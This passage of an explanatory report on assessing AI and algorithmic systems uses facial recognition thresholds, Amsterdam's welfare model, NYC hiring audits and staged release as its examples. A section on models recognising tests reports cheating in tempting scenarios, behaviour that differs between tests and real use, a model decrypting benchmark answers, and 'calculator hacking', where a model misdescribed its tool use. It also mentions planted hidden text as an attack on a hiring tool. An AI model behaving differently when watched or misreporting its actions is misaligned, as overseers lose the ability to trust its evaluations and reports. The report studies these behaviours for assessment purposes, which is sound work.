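Whether a stricter threshold looks fairer depends partly on whether the disparity is measured as a ratio or as a gap in percentage points. At the stricter threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches about 100 times as often as searches for White women (9.9% against 0.1%). At 0.70, the ratio was about five to one, but the gap was 57 percentage points instead of 10. An assessor who looked only at the ratio would have preferred 0.70, even though it did far more harm.

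A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false matches in the test but created racial differences in how often the software found people who were in the database. It found 97.9% of the Asian people, 91.3% of the White people and 86.9% of the Black people. A false match can make an innocent person a suspect, while a missed match may leave a victim's case unsolved. False matches could still occur in use because the police database is about 100 times as large as the test database, which makes a close resemblance more likely.

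The laboratory also estimated who would be falsely returned as the top match if the people searched for resembled those police arrest. Black women would make up 4% of these false matches without a threshold and 9% with a threshold of 0.70, although they made up only about 1% of arrests. But only 13% of searches would return anyone at that threshold, so the chance that a search wrongly puts a Black woman first would fall from about 4% to 1.2%. The threshold makes the errors more unequal but still protects every group.

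According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025), police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the rate given in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, searches with a potential match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500 a month.

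Those figures don't show how many useful leads the police lost, because a potential match may be the wrong person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 lost only 2.4% of the true matches and removed nearly all the false ones. However, most of the test photographs were good, and police often have to use worse ones, so they probably lost a larger share of true matches than the test did. They could have measured this loss by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds.

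According to the council's documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of facial recognition, replied that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The Home Office said human review was the safeguard, since a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every match. It had also bought a new algorithm that can run at settings with no significant differences between groups, and had asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

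Human review may well catch many false matches, but the laboratory didn't test it. Wilding and Boffey report that police forces knew of no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but that nobody knew how many people the police had questioned by mistake. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold in use, but the Home Office said the software finds over 99% of true matches at that setting. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the false matches were unequal.

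Oversight bodies also complained. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it disappointing that the data-protection regulator had not heard about the bias earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Preston, Lowe and colleagues wrote on behalf of police and crime commissioners, in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, that it "seems clear" that the police deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. In November 2026, the Home Office announced plans in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) for a law on such systems and an independent body that can enforce standards.

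A system can still be useful with a threshold that keeps false matches low. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, London's live facial recognition cameras used a threshold of 0.6 in 2024–25. They produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, and led to 962 arrests. Scores from different software aren't comparable, so this 0.6 may be stricter than a higher threshold elsewhere. The figures don't include any wanted people the cameras missed.

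The police apparently discovered their control's drawbacks only after adopting it, and the forces affected got it removed. The employer can avoid the same dispute by measuring each control's drawbacks before release and deciding who may relax the control.

### Controls for each risk

The order of preference in Article 9 gives the employer several possible controls for each finding.

| Risk | Change the design | Add a safeguard | Inform and train |
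|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Delete the instruction that favours unbroken employment | Have recruiters read a sample of rejected applications | Show recruiters the error rates for each group |
| Attack | Read only visible text, and give the tool no access to email or other files | Send suspicious files to a human reader | Show recruiters examples of planted text |
| Diversion | Accept files only through the application portal | Record every upload and flag unusual batches | List forbidden uses on the screen |
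| Weak control | Hold rejection letters for a week | Give the employer its own stop switch | Practise stopping the tool |

For bias, the evidence favours removing the cause, such as the cost target in the American health algorithm. Instructions not to discriminate are less dependable, since they failed in the more realistic hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks. The same researchers had more success neutralising the patterns in a model's internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, which kept bias below 2.5% in every setting they tried. An employer that rents a model usually can't do this itself and would have to ask the provider.

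Design changes also protect best against attacks, because planted text can't make the tool send email if the tool has no access to email. Detectors are weaker against skilled attackers but are still useful for catching copied text, as long as the employer sends flagged applications to a person instead of rejecting them.

Even a sound redesign can create a new risk. To ignore hidden text, the software might turn each page into an image and read the letters from that. If it misread unusual fonts or accented names, and these were more common in group B, the security measure would introduce bias. The team should compare reading errors in the two groups before adopting the redesign.

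There is much less evidence on diversion. A written prohibition doesn't stop misuse by itself, since some nudification sites were still online on the first day of the EU's ban. Technical limits on who can upload which files are probably more effective, but no study described so far measures this for a hiring tool, so the employer has to test the limits by trying to get round them itself.

Human review counts as a safeguard only if the employer has shown that it removes more errors than it adds. A stop switch doesn't need statistics like these because a drill can test directly whether it works.

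### The release table

The employer can now put its decisions in one table. All the figures are invented.

| Finding | Control | Test it must pass | Residual risk | Who accepts it | What would stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool may miss more qualified people in group B | Delete the instruction on unbroken employment, and read one in five rejected applications | Among 490 qualified people per group, group B's true positive rate is less than 5 points below group A's | About 12 people a year at the measured gap of 2 points, or 42 if the true gap is 7 | Board member for personnel | A gap of 5 points or more |
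| Hidden text can raise an applicant's rank | Read only visible text | None of 300 hidden texts reaches the model, and reading errors are no more common in group B | At most about 1 hidden text a year gets through, and visible false claims remain | Head of security | Any hidden text reaches the model |
| Managers can use the tool to choose whom to dismiss | Accept files only from applicants for open vacancies | A tester with a manager's login can't get 120 invented staff files scored, but genuine internal applicants can apply | A manager could use a public chatbot instead | The full board | Any staff file gets a score without a genuine application |
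| Only the provider can stop the tool, which takes 4 hours | Give the employer a stop switch, and hold rejection letters for a week | On a Friday evening, the tool stops within 15 minutes of a recruiter's alarm and no letters go out | About 13 more applications ranked, which recruiters can reread | Head of recruitment | A letter goes out, or nobody can reach the switch |

The 5-point limit in the first row allows for the test's margin of error, which is also about 5 points. A tool with a true gap of 10 points would have about a 3% chance of passing, and a tool with no gap would have about the same chance of failing.

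A good result in one row can't make up for a failure in another. Suppose the tool fails only the third test, because the tester manages to create a false vacancy and submit the staff files as applications. The employer would stop the release, and could then allow only recruiters to create vacancies and repeat the test. In a scheme that adds up points, such as Canada's, good answers elsewhere could partly hide the failure.

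The person who accepts a risk should be senior enough to refuse the release, and shouldn't be the person who gains most from it. The head of recruitment wants the shortlist quickly, so someone else should accept the risk of bias. Whoever accepts the risk should also have to review a new test and give approval before the control is later relaxed. Someone also has to look at the four residual risks together, because the total could be intolerable even if each risk is tolerable alone.

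### A smaller release, or none

If a control fails, the employer can still release the tool in a more limited form than planned. It could run the tool on live applications for several months without showing anyone the results, then compare the tool's recommendations with the recruiters' decisions. Alternatively, recruiters could draw up their own shortlist first and use the tool only to suggest people they had overlooked. The tool then couldn't directly remove anyone from the list, but its suggestions might still displace others if the number of interviews was fixed.

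Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras because of potential bias, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The force worked with the supplier on the software, commissioned further academic assessment and revised its procedures before saying it was ready to resume.

American regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition in its shops. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the regulators cited poor safeguards before deployment and more false matches in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Staff had searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

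The UK government considers it suitable to avoid a risk altogether when the potential harm and the cost of controlling it are both too high. Controls can also take so much time that they remove the reason for using the system. The hiring tool saves recruiters about 290 hours of reading the applications it rejects. Reading a sample of one in five takes 58 hours and reduces the saving to about 230. If recruiters found so many mistakes in the sample that they had to read every rejected application, the tool would save no time. The employer would then have a reason to deploy it only if recruiters found more of the qualified applicants with it than without it.

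## How well does an assessment predict what happens after release?

The tests in the employer's release table are useful only if the tool behaves much the same way once real applicants and recruiters use it. Amsterdam followed one system from its first bias test to live use, and disclosed enough for outsiders to see where the tests failed to predict its behavior.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors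 in a larger share of its investigations.

People could read how the model calculated its scores. The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, to give each application a risk score. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

The city chose to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. In May 2022 it tested the first version on recent applications, which investigators re-examined without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias and found that it ran in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women.

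The team then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else, and it did the reverse among cases that hadn't. The retrained model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran it on nearly 1,600 live applications.

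| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, tested offline | Non-Dutch | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, tested offline | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In late November 2023, the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

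Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who analysed the model, attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Suppose a hypothetical model flags 80% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that don't. If half of all applications deserve investigation, 73% of the model's flags are right, but if 7% do, only 17% are right.

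A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but it didn't target sex, and the bias by sex reversed too. Chance may partly explain the reversals, because the pilot was small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, which is 22% more. That 3.3-percentage-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points.

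### Did the assessment work?

One view is that the assessment succeeded, because the city measured bias in live use, found it and stopped before the system could affect many more people. Another is that it failed, because the reweighted model had passed the offline test on nationality and the city took that as permission to continue.

Both are partly right. The offline test predicted the direction of the bias poorly. Applicants were protected because the city measured the bias again in a pilot and an official was willing to end the project. That protection was incomplete, since flags in the pilot could lead to real investigations. The city also had not checked for bias based on whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that reweighting had widened the gap.

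Stopping also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had already measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this a decision in itself.

The Participation Council, a 15-member body of welfare recipients and advocates that advises the city, raised an objection that neither view answers. Its comments led the city to drop several inputs, including age. But in March 2022, before the first bias test, the council asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent.

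The city saw proportionality differently. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, argues that a more accurate model makes unnecessary investigations less common. This concerns how well the city screens people, but the council doubted that the city should score every applicant at all, which even a model with identical error rates for every group would do. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, suggested using the technology instead to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

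This kind of objection needs a political decision, preferably before the money is spent. City councillors learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

### Why behaviour changes after release

Amsterdam's training cases differed from the applications it ordinarily received, and an employer could make the same mistake. The employer's 1,000 test applications come from past vacancies, but a new advertising campaign may attract career changers with quite different résumés. Recruiters and applicants also adapt to the tool. Recruiters who read carefully during a trial may skim six months later, and applicants share advice about what the tool rewards.

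Updates can also make an assessment less predictive, because its results describe only the version tested. For example, GPT-5.1 introduced a misbehaviour that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a search. A fixed list of the previous model's known faults would not have included it.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how far pre-release estimates were from later behaviour. They used OpenAI's method, in which a new model continues real conversations from an earlier one. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then measured the rates in real use. They fixed the forecasts before looking at those rates, although the method included an improvement made after the release. They also analysed earlier releases retrospectively.

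When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen to be difficult, was right in 7 of the 13, about what random guessing would achieve. Across all the forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI.

The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was much further off. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. On average, the simulation was no more accurate than a naive forecast that nothing would change, though it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It helped mainly where behaviour changed substantially, which is where a warning is most useful.

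Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real working environment, such as tools that responded differently. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The employer can't assume the same accuracy for its own hiring tool, because the study excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, and a hiring tool involves both.

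### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

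Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models' ability to recognize tests rose from almost nothing to near the American level within a few months.

Recognising a test when asked isn't the same as noticing it unprompted, or acting on it. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice by themselves, assuming that the models answered honestly. Evidence about the effect on behaviour is less consistent:

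- **Better behaviour.** peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. One added line, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut cheating from 34% to 7% of runs. For Fable 5.1 the change was only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one situation, and its author calls the result very tentative.
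- **Worse behaviour.** Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.
- **Inflated ability.** On a test of finding obscure facts online, Claude Opus 4.6 in some cases recognised the test and decrypted its answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026).

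Hsu and Arnesen offer an explanation that may reconcile the first two results. Telling an agent what the test measured made a significant difference, while telling it only that it was in a test did not. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The line added for Fable 5.2 also stated what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked as a hint about the right behaviour.

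Anthropic's latest system card reports how often reviewers using interpretability tools linked a model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. They found this link in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card barely estimates whether awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without those estimates, a reader can't tell how to adjust the card's other results.

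Reflection takes a simpler approach with its Beam model. It compares how often Beam states that it is being tested during safety tests with how often it does so during real use. The rates were similar, except in a jailbreak test. Reflection acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

Realistic material helps an assessment predict behaviour after release because the model is less likely to classify it as a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and nearly all of the traditional test material. The employer can therefore use past applications and its normal instructions, without mentioning a test. It can also run the same applications again with a sentence saying that this is a check for bias. If the shortlist changes, the tool behaves differently when told it is being tested, and the run without that sentence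 is the better guide to ordinary use.

### What happened when a city required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of certain hiring tools since July 2023. Every year, an employer must have an independent auditor compare selection or scoring rates by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates. As *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, the law imposes no duties when an audit finds a disparity, so the employer may keep using the tool however large the gap is.

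Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for audit results. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue. An industry report estimates that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. These two figures can't be used to calculate how often companies violate the law, because not all such software falls under it and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. *Null Compliance*, an earlier study, pointed out that nobody can tell whether a missing audit is a violation without knowing which employers the law covers.

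The published audits are also weak evidence about the tools. In 53% of them, at least one group's selection or scoring rate was below four-fifths of the comparison group's. But 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the reported ratios would be below four-fifths. If they all belonged to the group in question, which Gerchick and colleagues consider unlikely, 70% could be.

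About 16% of the audit reports used substitute data in place of real applicants, and at least one of these used scores from a random-number generator. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Such an audit can't predict what the tool will do at that company, because employers set different cutoffs and hire for different jobs.

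New York State's Comptroller, its chief auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

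Published impact assessments can be just as misleading if nobody updates them. Amsterdam completed several for Smart Check, including assessments of data protection and human rights. The city's Algorithm Register still contains statements from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects cases better than staff. The pilot's results supported neither claim. The entry lists the system as out of use but omits those results, even though it was last changed almost two years after the city stopped the project. Readers would need to see the outcome next to each prediction to learn from the assessment.

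### Who should do the assessing?

**Developers** have the best access because they can test throughout development and are usually the only ones who can replay private conversations or examine a model's internal activity. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. But developers also profit from a release and choose which results to publish. The complaint about the missing figure for the effect of test recognition is an example, because outsiders can't calculate that figure themselves.

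Paid auditors are separate from the developer but depend on clients for their income. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor in New York that labelled tools as having "passed" even when it lacked group data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A published pass is therefore weak evidence by itself, although payment may not be the reason no failures appear. Companies might not publish them, or might stop using a tool that fails. The rules also leave auditors a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

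Governments can demand access and punish companies that refuse, but they need staff who know what to look for. New York's enforcers didn't consult the city's technology office when they judged possible violations. A public body can also have a stake in the system it assesses, as Amsterdam did when it assessed its own.

**Independent researchers and journalists** have the most freedom to ask awkward questions. Lighthouse Reports, for example, looked at parents, which the city hadn't done. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them and returned the totals. This arrangement required trust, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators of language models generally can't see private user conversations. When its researchers used a public collection of chats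 instead, the average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Such forecasts are still useful to someone who has no other data.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists several new arrangements that lawmakers and companies are proposing: audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models, a single independent testing body, government approval before release, and outside assessors working inside AI companies. It warns that a badly designed scheme could protect companies more than the public, and cites New York's law as too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

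No single assessor has access, expertise and independence, so it makes sense to divide the work. For the hiring tool, the provider could run the model and the employer could supply past applications. An outsider could choose the test cases and decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results. The outsider could also slip in some cases with known answers to check that the others ran the test properly. Applicants' representatives should be able to add questions, including whether the employer should use the tool at all. The contract should let the outsider publish the results even if the tool fails.

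### Releasing in stages

A staged release exposes a system to real conditions gradually, with a decision between stages. Amsterdam had two stages before full use, a check without consequences and then a live pilot. The employer could plan three stages, as in this invented schedule.

| Stage | What the employer can learn | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tool on 1,000 live applications without showing recruiters the results | Whether current applicants differ from those in the test | Selection rates differ from the test by more than chance would explain |
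| Let recruiters use it for another 1,000, while a separate panel reads every rejected application | How recruiters respond to the shortlist | Their review adds more errors than it removes |
| Use it for all applications, and read one in five rejected ones | Whether results drift after an update or a change in behaviour | Group B's true positive rate falls 5 points or more below group A's |

The first stage can show whether the population has changed, but not how people react, because nobody sees the output. The second shows how they react while the panel can still restore people the tool wrongly rejected. Amsterdam may have lacked a direct comparison with its old process. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

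A serious failure that never occurs in a small stage of 1,000 applications could still occur about 30 times a year in full use. Finding enough qualified people from group B to check the 5-point limit would take roughly ten months, even if the employer included every application, so a pilot of a few weeks can catch a large gap but can't rule out a small one.

Pilots are even weaker evidence about attacks. A pilot that covers a tenth of the year's applications would contain about ten planted texts, and a skilled attacker has little reason to try until the tool is in wide use. Recruiters may also behave unusually well while they know someone is watching. The employer therefore needs adversarial tests before the pilot, and should repeat its measurements of recruiters some months after release.

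When Smart Check's results came in, the pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. More time can be reasonable after a small trial with puzzling results, but each extension of the pilot exposes more people to a system that has failed its test. Further work should therefore return to the earlier stage, where the model's output had no consequences for applicants.
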